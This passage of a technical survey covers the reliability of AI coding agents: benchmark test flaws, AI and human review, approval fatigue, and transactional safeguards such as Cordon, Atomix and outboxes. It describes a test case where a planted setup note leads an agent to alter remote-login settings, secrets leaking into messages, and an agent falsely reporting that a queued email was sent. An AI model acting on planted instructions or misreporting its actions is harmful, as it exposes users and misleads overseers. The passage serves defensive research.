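Software tests have the same problem, even when experts have screened them. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems, a model receives a bug report and hidden tests check its fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each one, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

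In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what was described. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three. OpenAI had picked problems that a model had trouble solving, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the ones it found already make up about 16% of the 500.

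OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that incomplete fixes passed.

The company Datacurve measured both errors by having a model judge which fixes really worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct fixes and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If 80 out of 100 fixes were correct, tests with those error rates would reject about 19 correct fixes and 18 wrong ones, so a rejected fix would have about an even chance of being correct. Better tests are possible, since those of another benchmark, DeepSWE, rejected only 1.1% of correct fixes and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones.

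### Asking a second model

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 fixes that agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model could read the code and run its own tests.

Opus 5.5 accepted 37 of the 55 wrong fixes at low effort, 26 at medium and 25 at high. It rejected only two of the 35 correct fixes at any setting. The smaller Sonnet and Haiku models accepted 27 and 28 wrong fixes at high effort. If one fix in six is wrong, a review by Opus at high effort raises the share of correct fixes from 83% before review to 91% among the fixes it accepts, for about 12 cents a review. That may be worth paying for, but it wouldn't be safe as the only check.

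The stricter standard has the same weakness as the tests that OpenAI audited. A model that compared the stricter tests with the bug reports classified the tested behaviour as clearly required for only 6 of the 55 wrong fixes, and as not required for 32. Some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may therefore have been sound decisions. Opus also seemed to have memorised many of the official fixes during training, so it might perform differently on a company's private code.

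### Asking a person

Careful human review finds errors that tests miss. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected fixes were just badly written, but others didn't fix the bug or broke something else.

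The reviewers' judgement was noisy, as they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. METR adjusted its "roughly half" result to allow for this. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The conditions were also favourable, because the reviewers knew the code, METR paid them for their time, and the original fixes averaged about 17 changed lines.

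At work, reviewers often have far more to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect) as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

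| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The code didn't obviously get worse. Engineers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But He et al. point out that these measures miss many defects, so they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Reviewers were still checking AI-written changes, which drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

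Public projects show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines in open-source AI research projects had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests had no review at all. That figure partly reflects the kind of project, because in projects that also had human-written pull requests, the AI-written ones were slightly more likely than the human-written ones to get a review. However, among the reviewed pull requests in those projects, only 8% of the AI-written ones were reviewed by people alone, compared with 25% of the human-written ones.

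Practice may also make reviewers more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The reviewers approved 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule out that these changes happened because the agents improved over the seven months studied.

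Requests to approve single commands get even less scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

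Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that classifier the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But the figures fit what Zhong and colleagues found in 290 reports of damaged files. User approval played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent run commands without asking.

### What to show the reviewer

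Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. They probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds, but they can at least judge a plan by what it proposes. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, doesn't show which files the script will change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in current products are like this, a raw command on one line.

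A list of changed lines helps, but a long one is tiring to read. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that adds three things to the list. The system first states the purpose of the change, which a model infers from the developer's conversation with the agent. It then compares that purpose with a separate summary of what the code now does, written without access to the conversation, and flags unfinished work and risky changes that nobody requested. Finally, it ranks the few places that most need a person's attention. On 118 test changes, the system's scores for how far the agent had strayed agreed closely with human scores.

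Showing more material on the screen can also slow reviewers down. In an earlier trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who saw AI-suggested fixes spent 5.5% longer on each review because they felt obliged to check the suggestions too. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the suggestions and let reviewers choose whether to open them.

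Meta also lets a change skip human review if it passes a series of automatic checks, including a risk score and a review by a model (*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026). This leaves people more time for risky changes, provided the risk score is reliable.

For the price job, a preview could fit on one screen:

- Request: raise all prices by 3%, refresh the quote, email it to the customer.
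- Products: 1,000 prices checked, no rows added or deleted.
- Total: $50,000.00 before, $51,500.12 after.
- Largest rise: 5.9%, on a washer that went from $0.17 to $0.18.
- Quote total: $1,710.00 before, $1,761.30 after.
- Outside the request: one customer's discount changed from 5% to 4%.
- Waiting to be sent: one email, with its address and full text.

The last line is included because a file comparison leaves out what the agent does elsewhere. For the same reason, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) treats reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions as separate jobs. Ordinary software should fill in the figures from the staged data, and the reviewer can then accept or reject the whole transaction. Here the reviewer would probably reject it and ask about the discount.

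## How can effects be held back until the whole task has been checked?

A reviewer who notices the changed discount can reject the whole price job only if the email hasn't been sent yet. It isn't enough to approve the email on its own when the agent asks to send it, because some faults don't show up in any single call.

Chen and colleagues, who designed Cordon, give the example of an agent diagnosing an outage. The agent reads the application's logs, which contain an API key. It runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message for the on-call team's Slack channel. Someone approving these calls one by one would have good reason to allow each, since the agent needs the logs, summaries are routine, and the team is expecting a message. But if the summary includes the key, the message shows it to everyone in the channel.

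A filter on outgoing messages could search for the key, but it would miss a key that was encoded or split in two in the summary, and it can't trace where the text of a message came from. More generally, no check can distinguish a safe run from an unsafe one if the data it inspects is the same in both.

### What Cordon keeps until the end

Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and treats the whole task as one transaction. It keeps file changes in a private copy that only the agent can see. When the agent runs a command, Cordon runs it on a copy of the working folder, by default without network access, and records which files the command created, changed or deleted.

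Messages and other external effects go into an outbox, a queue that releases nothing until the transaction commits. Each entry records the destination, the content, any approval it still needs, an idempotency key, and whether the message has gone out.

Cordon also records lineage, or which earlier result each result came from. When the agent reads the log, Cordon gives the result an identifier, then links the summary to the log and the Slack message to the summary. These links remain even if the key's exact text has disappeared. This is cautious. If the summary mentioned only a database timeout at 9:14, Cordon would presumably still hold the harmless message until someone approved it, because the log contained a key.

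The task goes through three stages:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works as usual while Cordon collects the file changes, the waiting messages and the links between results.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the whole collection against nine rules. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an outside destination that nobody has authorised. Another limits when untrusted input, such as text from a web page, can lead to a change in sensitive files. A third ties each approval to one action, one destination and a limited time, so permission to post in one channel doesn't cover another.
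3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon moves the changed files into the real folder and releases the messages. Otherwise it throws the private copy away and cancels the messages.

In the outage example, the path from log to summary to Slack breaks the first rule, so the message never leaves.

This design would suit the quote workbook and the email in the price job, but not the price table, because Cordon's private copy covers only files and some configuration settings. A table on a remote server would still need its own database transaction or branch.

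### If the computer crashes during the commit

Cordon can't move files and send messages in a single step, so a crash can fall between the two. Before it does either, it writes a commit manifest. This lists the staged files, the planned deletions and the waiting messages, along with a token from the validation stage. After a restart, Cordon works out what to do from the last state it recorded:

| When the crash came | What Cordon does after restarting |
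|---|---|
| Before any command ran | Aborts the task |
| While commands were running | Asks a person, because it can't tell how far they got |
| During validation | Validates again |
| After writing the manifest, before finishing the commit | Finishes if the staged files and their targets still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
| After handing over a message | Doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

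The manifest lets a half-finished commit to a folder go forward safely, as the commit record does for a database. The last row is different because no local record can prove that the mail service did nothing with a message. Cordon therefore risks leaving a quote unsent, with a note for someone to look into it, rather than sending it twice.

### Forty-five risky jobs

To test the design, Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows by pairing each of nine kinds of existing defence with each of five kinds of risk. The risks were writes to sensitive files, such writes hidden inside commands, secrets in outgoing messages, disguised secrets in uploads, and mass deletions. The researchers represented each existing defence with an adapter, a small imitation that they wrote.

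| Protection | Stopped before commit | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters modelled on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, a setup note led the agent to run a routine-looking helper command, which added a line to the computer's settings for remote logins. A check on the tool call covered only the note and the command's name. Cordon ran the command on a copy, detected the changed settings file and blocked the commit. In another workflow, a clean-up command deleted many files inside a folder where the agent had permission to work. A sandbox would allow that, but Cordon counted the staged deletions, which exceeded its limit. If a rule pauses an agent after 1,000 deletions, those files are already lost, whereas Cordon applies its limit before any file is deleted.

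The researchers designed the workflows around the risks that Cordon targets, so the perfect score shows that the mechanism works on those faults but is little evidence of how often it would stop others. They also tested each existing defence alone on its five workflows. A company that used several defences together might stop more than 14.

Cordon can also stop an effect and ask a person whether to allow it. When the researchers approved every request, the 45 runs produced 45 requests, and the average run took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. If people approved Cordon's requests as readily as Claude Code's users approve commands, many of the blocked effects would presumably go out anyway, although a request that shows the path from log to message gives people more information for the decision.

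In 15 trials with failed jobs, Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. Git's `restore` and `reset` commands took 11 to 12 milliseconds and typically left 73 differences behind, mostly in files Git wasn't tracking, and no job could continue. Adding Git's `clean` command fixed 12 of the 15 trials but failed where a job had changed a file's permissions. Cordon's rollback is faster partly because it does more work in advance. The whole sequence of failed step, rollback and check took 179 milliseconds with Cordon and 100 to 111 with Git.

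Cordon didn't lower the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks either. On part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent completed 90% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, it completed every task with and without Cordon. These tests measured completion, so they don't show how many harmless messages Cordon held up.

### Outboxes outside the laboratory

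Programmers used outboxes long before agents existed. If a conventional program commits the new prices and then crashes before emailing the quote, the customer never gets the quote. If it sends the email first and the commit fails, the customer gets a quote based on prices that were never saved. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls this second mistake premature externalization, and gives the example of a job offer that is sent before the company decides against it.

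The remedy in *Pattern: Transactional outbox* (Richardson, 2025) is to save the email in a database table in the same transaction that raises the prices, so that either both are saved or neither is. A separate program, the relay, then reads the table and sends the emails it finds. If the relay crashes after sending an email but before recording that it did so, it will send the email again. The receiving service therefore has to recognise repeats, which it can do with an idempotency key.

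GitHub runs an outbox for agents that work on code repositories. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can read the repository but can't write to it. When the agent tries to open an issue or post a comment, the software adds the request to a file. After the agent exits, ordinary code discards any kind of request that the workflow's author didn't allow, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. A separate job with write permission then carries out the remaining requests.

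This approach permits only the actions on a list, so an agent could send something like the false tip to the Philadelphia police only if someone had allowed it to submit forms.

An outbox delays messages but doesn't make them succeed or fail together. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) guarantees that each request either succeeds or fails completely, but treats a batch as "best-effort". If an agent requests a new issue and a comment elsewhere announcing it, the comment can still appear even if the issue isn't created. Separate runs don't coordinate with each other.

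### Which effects have to wait

Some calls can't wait in an outbox because the agent needs their results. An agent that is planning a trip may need the hotel's confirmation before it can arrange a car to the right address. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore sort effects into three classes and treat each differently:

| Class | Example | During the task | On commit | On abort |
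|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A hotel reservation | Happens at once | Stays | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | A change to a local file | Waits in a private store | Atomix makes the change | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | An email | Waits | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

Outsiders can see reversible effects before the commit. For example, a hotel sees a reservation, and cancelling it may incur a fee. Undoing these effects therefore depends on compensation, as in a saga. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) sets a stricter rule for steps that an agent starts early on a guess. Such a step may run only if it changes nothing, repeating it would overwrite the first result, or its effect stays in a queue until someone has checked the guess.

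The programmer who connects a tool to Atomix chooses the class, and a wrong choice removes the protection. For example, an email labelled as reversible would be sent immediately, before the whole task has been checked.

### Two agents and one booking

Even if an email is held back until its own task has finished, it can turn out to be wrong, because another agent still working on the same booking may change it. Atomix deals with this in three steps.

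Atomix first records every resource that a transaction reads or may change, such as a booking, a file or a mailbox. Each call also gets a number, called its epoch, from a counter. When all of the transaction's calls have returned, the orchestrator, which is the program that runs the agents, seals the transaction. If the agent tries to read or change anything after that, Atomix aborts the transaction. Without the seal, a transaction could be cleared to commit and then read or change a resource that had not been checked.

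A sealed transaction *T* may commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ e(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* touched.

Here e(*T*) is the highest epoch among *T*'s reads and effects. The frontier of a resource marks how far earlier work on it has finished. The orchestrator moves the frontier up to *e* only when every transaction with an epoch below *e* that touched the resource has committed or aborted. It doesn't wait for transactions at *e*, because *T* would then be waiting for itself.

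Finally, Atomix checks whether anything the transaction read has changed since. Suppose a customer has a hotel booking for 9 June. Agent A has to move it to 10 June, and agent B has to email the customer a confirmation. The booking is at version 3 and its frontier is at 5.

| Step | What happens | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asks the hotel to change the date, as epoch 5. The hotel is slow to answer. | 5 |
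| 2 | B reads the booking, which still says 9 June, as epoch 6. It queues an email confirming 9 June, as epoch 7. | 5 |
| 3 | B's transaction is complete, but 5 is less than 7, so it waits. | 5 |
| 4 | The hotel confirms 10 June. A's transaction has epoch 5, so it commits, and the booking moves to version 4. | 5 |
| 5 | No earlier work on the booking remains, so the orchestrator moves the frontier to 7. B now passes the rule. | 7 |
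| 6 | B read version 3, but the booking is at version 4. Atomix aborts B and discards the email. | 7 |
| 7 | B starts again as epochs 8 and 9, reads 10 June and queues a new email. The frontier moves to 9, and the email goes out. | 9 |

B also used the customer's mailbox, but no other agent was using it, so only the booking could delay B. Software that sent the email at step 2 would have given the customer the wrong date. Software with only the frontier rule would have made the same mistake, because it would have held the email until its turn and then sent it, still confirming 9 June.

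Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by having four agents cancel and change the same orders. With the complete system, no conflicting writes got through. Without the version check, about five per run did. Replacing the separate frontiers with a single one for everything was just as safe but made agents wait 113 milliseconds on average.

### How Atomix did when tools failed

To test recovery, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 on the part of τ-bench where agents handle orders for an online shop, and made 30% of tool calls go wrong at random. Some calls failed before doing anything. Others took effect but returned an error, timed out or arrived twice. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unfinished repairs.

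Atomix had clean successes in 17 of 30 tasks (57%). Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work from there had 16 (53%), and the six other methods had between 0% and 7%. The top two were too close to separate, both here and in a larger run where 10% of calls failed. In that run, Atomix had 67 clean successes out of 114 and the checkpoint method had 61. The model tested, GPT-4.1, is now old and completed only six of ten tasks even without any faults, so its own mistakes probably account for many of the failures.

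The researchers tested the methods on 500 tasks that failed or became invalid after the agent had asked to send an email, and 500 in which the email should have gone out. Every method sent all 500 valid emails, but the methods differed in how many of the others they sent.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |
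| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Separate try, confirm and cancel steps for each tool | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Compensation did badly because it starts only after the email has been sent. Replaying from a checkpoint could send the email again. Two older techniques did as well as Atomix, so the result supports holding emails back in general more than Atomix in particular. Atomix adds convenience. The researchers estimate that connecting a tool to it takes about 17 lines of code, compared with 50 for the try, confirm and cancel steps and 30 for locks with a log. The researchers wrote all the competing versions themselves, so a commercial product might do better.

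### Checking content and checking order

Both systems delay the email, but they look for different faults while it waits. Cordon examines what the task produced and where it came from. Atomix examines whether the moment is right, given what other agents are doing. In the price job they would catch different mistakes:

| Fault in the price job | Cordon | Atomix |
|---|---|---|
| The email includes profit margins from a hidden sheet | Holds the email, if the company has marked the sheet as secret | Sends it |
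| Another agent changes a price after this one has read it | None of the nine rules covers this | Discards the email and starts again, if the other agent also uses Atomix |
| The workbook refresh fails | Discards the staged files and the email | Undoes the price changes and discards the email |
| Every price rises by 30% | Commits | Commits |

Neither system has any information about what the prices should be. Mohammadi and colleagues tried 22 changes that broke a task's own rules, and Atomix committed all 22. Atomix lets a company add a custom check that runs just before the commit, and with one in place it committed none of them. The test for a total of $51,500 belongs at this point, and a lineage check like Cordon's would too. The transaction is already sealed by then, so a check can cover everything the task did.

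### When starting again costs too much

In the booking example, agent B had to redo a short email. An agent that had to restart after 40 minutes would lose much more work. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to keep agents in order without long waits or complete restarts.

In their main example, two agents worked on a cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. A faulty update had put three services on a bad software version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to set up a canary for one of them. A canary is a trial copy that later takes a small share of real traffic. A listed the services before the canary existed, and B copied the service's software version before A had repaired that service. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad version. If either agent had finished before the other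 started, the canary would have had the good version.

The agents never changed the same thing, so giving each its own files or services would not have helped. B's mistake came from what it had read. The researchers ran the same job in several ways:

| Method | Time | Canary on the good version? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 seconds | No |
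| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Checking at the end and starting again | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

With locks, each agent held something the other needed, so the software had to stop and restart B. With a check at the end, A's repairs invalidated everything B had done, because B had read the whole cluster at the start. B threw away about 32 seconds of work.

CoAgent fixes the agents' order at the start and lets them all work on the live system at once. When A repaired the service, CoAgent notified B that the version it had copied was out of date. B read the version again, worked out that only the canary's version depended on it, and corrected that with one command. If two changes to the same thing arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them, using an undo that each tool prepares before it acts. Emails and payments can't be undone, so CoAgent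 refuses them until every agent earlier in the order has committed, then notifies the waiting agent that it can go ahead.

Across ten pairs of tasks that the researchers designed to conflict, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other. Using locks was only 4% faster than running them one after the other, and starting again was slower. But in five of CoAgent's 100 runs, the agent wrongly decided that a notification didn't matter. The agents used a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a stronger one would probably make this mistake less often. Even so, a company might not want the accuracy of its price table to depend on an agent's judgement of which changes matter.

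*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends taking a lock before the agent reads anything, so that no model time is wasted. In its tests, one agent wrote a support ticket twice, while a second agent read the first version and passed its conclusion to a third. The software checked only agents that had written something, so it missed the outdated conclusion. The agents in Lyu and colleagues' test took locks as they went along, which led them to block each other. Locking everything first avoids that, but only if someone knows in advance what the agent will need. This is easy for the price job because the agent needs only one table and one workbook, and colleagues could probably do without them for a few minutes.

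### What the agent sees while its email waits

An agent expects a result from every call, even one that only queues an email. Atomix returns an acknowledgement that the email is queued. GitHub's tool returns `{"result":"success"}`, although no issue or comment exists yet. To refer to an issue it has just requested, the agent uses a temporary name that begins with `aw_`, which GitHub later replaces with the real number.

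GitHub checks some limits straight away. If a comment mentions 15 people and the maximum is 10, the agent gets an error while it can still shorten the list. Other problems, such as a repository that doesn't accept issues, appear only after the agent has exited and can no longer try something else.

The word "success" could also mislead the agent. In the price job, the agent might tell the sales manager that the customer has the quote. If the transaction then aborts, Atomix or Cordon can discard the email, but neither can retract what the agent told the manager. A more accurate result would be "Queued, not sent. This email will go out if the task passes its checks." An even safer design would have the surrounding software wait for the commit, then use the outbox's records to report what was sent.

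### Tasks that need a reply

Suppose the agent emails a customer to ask whether they want 10 or 12 units of product 812. The email won't be sent until the transaction commits, which can't happen until the agent has finished, and the agent can't finish without the answer. Atomix can return a stand-in for the mail service's acknowledgement, but not for the customer's reply.

Lyu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with live systems. An agent repairing a cluster has to apply a change and see what happens before it can choose the next step. CoAgent can allow this because most changes to a cluster can be undone, unlike an email sent to a customer.

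The solution is to split the job into two transactions. The first contains only the question to the customer, which someone can check and approve separately. After it commits, the email goes out and the agent stops. When the customer answers, a second transaction reads the current prices, raises them, refreshes the workbook and queues the quote. The price increase should wait for this second transaction because otherwise, if the customer takes three days to answer, the company has new prices and an old quote for those three days.

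The question also has to be safe to send whatever happens later. "Would you like 10 units or 12?" still makes sense if the price rise never goes through. "Would you like 10 units or 12 at $82.40?" offers the customer a price that isn't in effect yet, and the company may have to honour it.

Services designed for agents could remove some of these waits. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services attach a task's identifier to everything the task does, so that they can reverse it all together. They would also accept a change only if what the task had read was still true, and offer lightweight private copies to experiment on. A hotel's system could then provisionally give the agent a real room at a real price. The agent would still have to send the customer its question with no way to take it back, because the customer has to read it before answering.

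## What can be repaired once an effect has left the system?

An outbox only delays an email until the transaction commits, and some effects can't wait that long. If an effect turns out to be wrong after it has left the system, someone has to repair it.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, made an early case for relying on repair. They argued that people find it hard to read an agent's proposed code and predict what it will do, but much easier to judge the result. Letting the agent act first is reasonable only if someone can undo the action or if the worst possible damage is small enough to accept. They use the term "damage confinement" for limiting the damage in advance.

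The GoEx software keeps a table that pairs each action with one that reverses it. Developers can fill in the table beforehand. Otherwise, a model proposes the reverse action and GoEx records whether it worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once". Even one mistake may be too many when the action is a large payment. Reversing a Slack message requires identifying the messages to delete, as well as having a delete command. Some reversals also need preparation. For example, software can restore a deleted email only if it saved a copy first.

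A sent email has no reverse action, so GoEx relies on confinement, which limits what the agent can do. A user might let the agent read email but not send it, which is safe but rules out the price job. GoEx also searches each request for the names of services and releases only the passwords that the request seems to need. An agent told to email a quote would get access to email but not to the company's bank, though it could still send the wrong quote.

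Patil and colleagues presented a design, and didn't measure how often a model's proposed reversals work.

### Running the steps backwards

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. Its example is a trip with five bookings: a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. Each booking has a matching cancellation. If the second hotel is full, the software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. It stores the confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines it needs to do this.

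Running compensations in reverse order is usually right because later steps build on earlier ones. An agent that opens a customer account and places an order on it has to cancel the order before closing the account. In the price job, though, the agent raised the prices first and refreshed the workbook second, so the workbook's compensation runs first. If that compensation is to refresh the workbook again, it will pick up the raised prices, which are still in the table. Restoring a saved copy of the old workbook avoids this.

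Chang and Geng's experiments tested planning on four scheduling problems and didn't measure how often compensation succeeds, but one result shows why the software should keep its own record of what has happened. In a plan for a wedding day, a guest, Pat, reached the airport at 12:40. After a traffic alert at 1:00, DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which Pat set off for the airport at 1:05. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but an agent that loses track of its past actions can't identify which ones to undo.

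Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, gave most of the job to ordinary software. RAC logs every tool call before it runs and adds the result afterwards. When a call fails, RAC does the following:

1. It tries again, if the error looks temporary.
2. It asks a model for another way to do the same thing, and tries that.
3. If both fail, it works backwards through the log and compensates every completed call.
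4. It tells the agent what it has undone, and the agent continues from there.

RAC looks for each compensation first in the developer's settings, then in the tool's own description, where the provider can name the tool that reverses it. If neither specifies one, RAC prompts a model for it. RAC also has to find the right inputs, such as the confirmation number for a flight it wants to cancel.

A compensation can fail too. RAC then reports the error to the user and, in the published pseudocode, stops. If the Berlin hotel refused the cancellation, RAC would stop before trying to cancel the flight, so both would stay booked even though the airline might have accepted.

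A more worrying choice is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects when it finds no compensation for it. Perera and colleagues explain that many harmless tools, such as one that prints text, have no inverse, and that raising an error for each of them would make RAC unusable. But a tool that sends email has no inverse either, so RAC could skip the quote email and report a complete rollback even though the customer already has the quote. It would be safer for providers to mark the harmless tools and for RAC to list every other uncompensated call for a person to review.

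### What the tests of compensation found

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and a plain agent, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simulated airline customer service, RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded in 97% of tasks, and the plain agent succeeded in 82%. A task also counted as a success if the agent declined it without leaving any effects behind.

In a harder problem, the agent has to book flights for three people, and the third booking always fails. The right response is to cancel the other two bookings. RAC did this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the plain agent in none. With GPT-5.4 as the model instead, every method failed all three runs.

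RAC also recorded 15 compensations on this problem, where two cancellations would have been enough, perhaps because the agent kept rebooking after each rollback. The extra cancellations are free in a simulation, but a real airline might charge for each one.

Three runs per problem are too few to rank the methods. RAC's developers also ran the comparison themselves and had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would work.

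### What a compensation leaves behind

Even a compensation that works perfectly doesn't restore the earlier state of the world:

| Effect | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A hotel booking | Cancelling it | A fee, if the free period has passed |
| A card charged twice | Refunding one charge | The customer was short of the money until the refund arrived |
| A Slack message | Deleting it | Anyone who read it still knows what it said |
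| A quote with the wrong price | A second email withdrawing it | The customer has both emails, and may already have accepted the first |

In the tests of duplicated actions described earlier, Li therefore counted a duplicate even if the agent later compensated for it: "a refunded double charge was still charged".

A correction email is also an action that nobody can undo, so it needs the same checks as the original. It should give the number of the quote it withdraws. If the agent rushes the correction and gets the price wrong again, the customer will have three different prices.

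Some effects can be reversed only for a limited time. In *NaSh*, a design for a command line that accepts plain-language requests, Gyawali, Achalla and colleagues (2025) proposed that each call to a service return an "undo context" along with its result. This would contain the information needed to reverse the call and any deadline for doing so. A service that calls several others would pass on the earliest of their deadlines. For example, if a travel service books a hotel that can be cancelled until 6 p.m. and a train that can be cancelled until 4 p.m., the agent would receive a 4 p.m. deadline for undoing the whole trip. Any check of the itinerary would have to finish by then.

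Gyawali and colleagues expect that some services could undo an action but not the payment for it, and that others could undo nothing. Knowing this beforehand would still help. Atomix, for example, relies on a programmer to label each effect as reversible or not, and the service's provider is better placed to know. But the proposal would mean a lot of work for providers, who would have to write an undo routine for every call that can have one.

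### When the service acts but the reply disappears

All of this assumes that the agent has an accurate record of which actions took effect. If a service carries out a request but its reply gets lost, the agent receives only an error and has to decide whether to resend the request.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope once an effect has left the system. An agent can fail because it recovers badly or because it couldn't do the task anyway, so the benchmark ran every trial twice from the same starting point, once with a fault and once without. In the faulty run, a service carried out a request but its reply never reached the agent. The benchmark checked both the final state and a log of every effect, because the final state can look right even after a customer has paid twice.

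The main study had 2,880 such pairs across 12 workflows, including renewing a subscription and paging an engineer. Agents succeeded in 83.54% of the trials without a fault. Of the pairs in which they succeeded without a fault, they recovered from the lost reply in only 46.72%.

The table shows results by method. Recovery is the share of trials that succeeded with the fault, out of those that had succeeded without it. The duplicate figures cover all trials.

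| Method | Small models: recovery | Small models: duplicates | Commercial models: recovery | Commercial models: duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resend after any error | 42.77% | 53.33% | 21.48% | 58.44% |
| Resend with an idempotency key | 53.49% | 45.42% | 33.20% | 47.81% |
| Resend, with a local journal of calls | 43.89% | 51.67% | 21.89% | 57.50% |
| Resend with a key that every service honours | Not tested | Not tested | 97.24% | 0% |

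Keys helped so little because most of the services ignored them. Only three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognises keys, and there the small models recovered every time. Three more were safe to repeat anyway, because, for instance, Git won't create the same tag twice. The other six had no protection, and in five of them resending with a key produced a duplicate in all 400 trials.

The local journal did hardly better than plain resending, because it records only what the agent sent. The agent already has that information and needs to find out whether the service acted on the request.

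The small models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are far weaker than the models companies now use for agents. Sah and colleagues later repeated the study with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which recovered even less often. The basic method resends after any error, so the figures mostly measure the retry rule rather than the models' judgement. In Li's tests, where the models chose how to respond, the strongest almost never duplicated an action when only the reply was lost. Sah and colleagues tested only 12 workflows, too few to establish statistically that keys beat plain resending overall.

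In the last row of the table, where every service honoured keys, the commercial models recovered in 741 of the 762 trials they could do, with no duplicates. In 17 of the 21 failures, the model service returned an error before the agent had done anything, and in the other four the agent failed later in the task.

### Looking before resending

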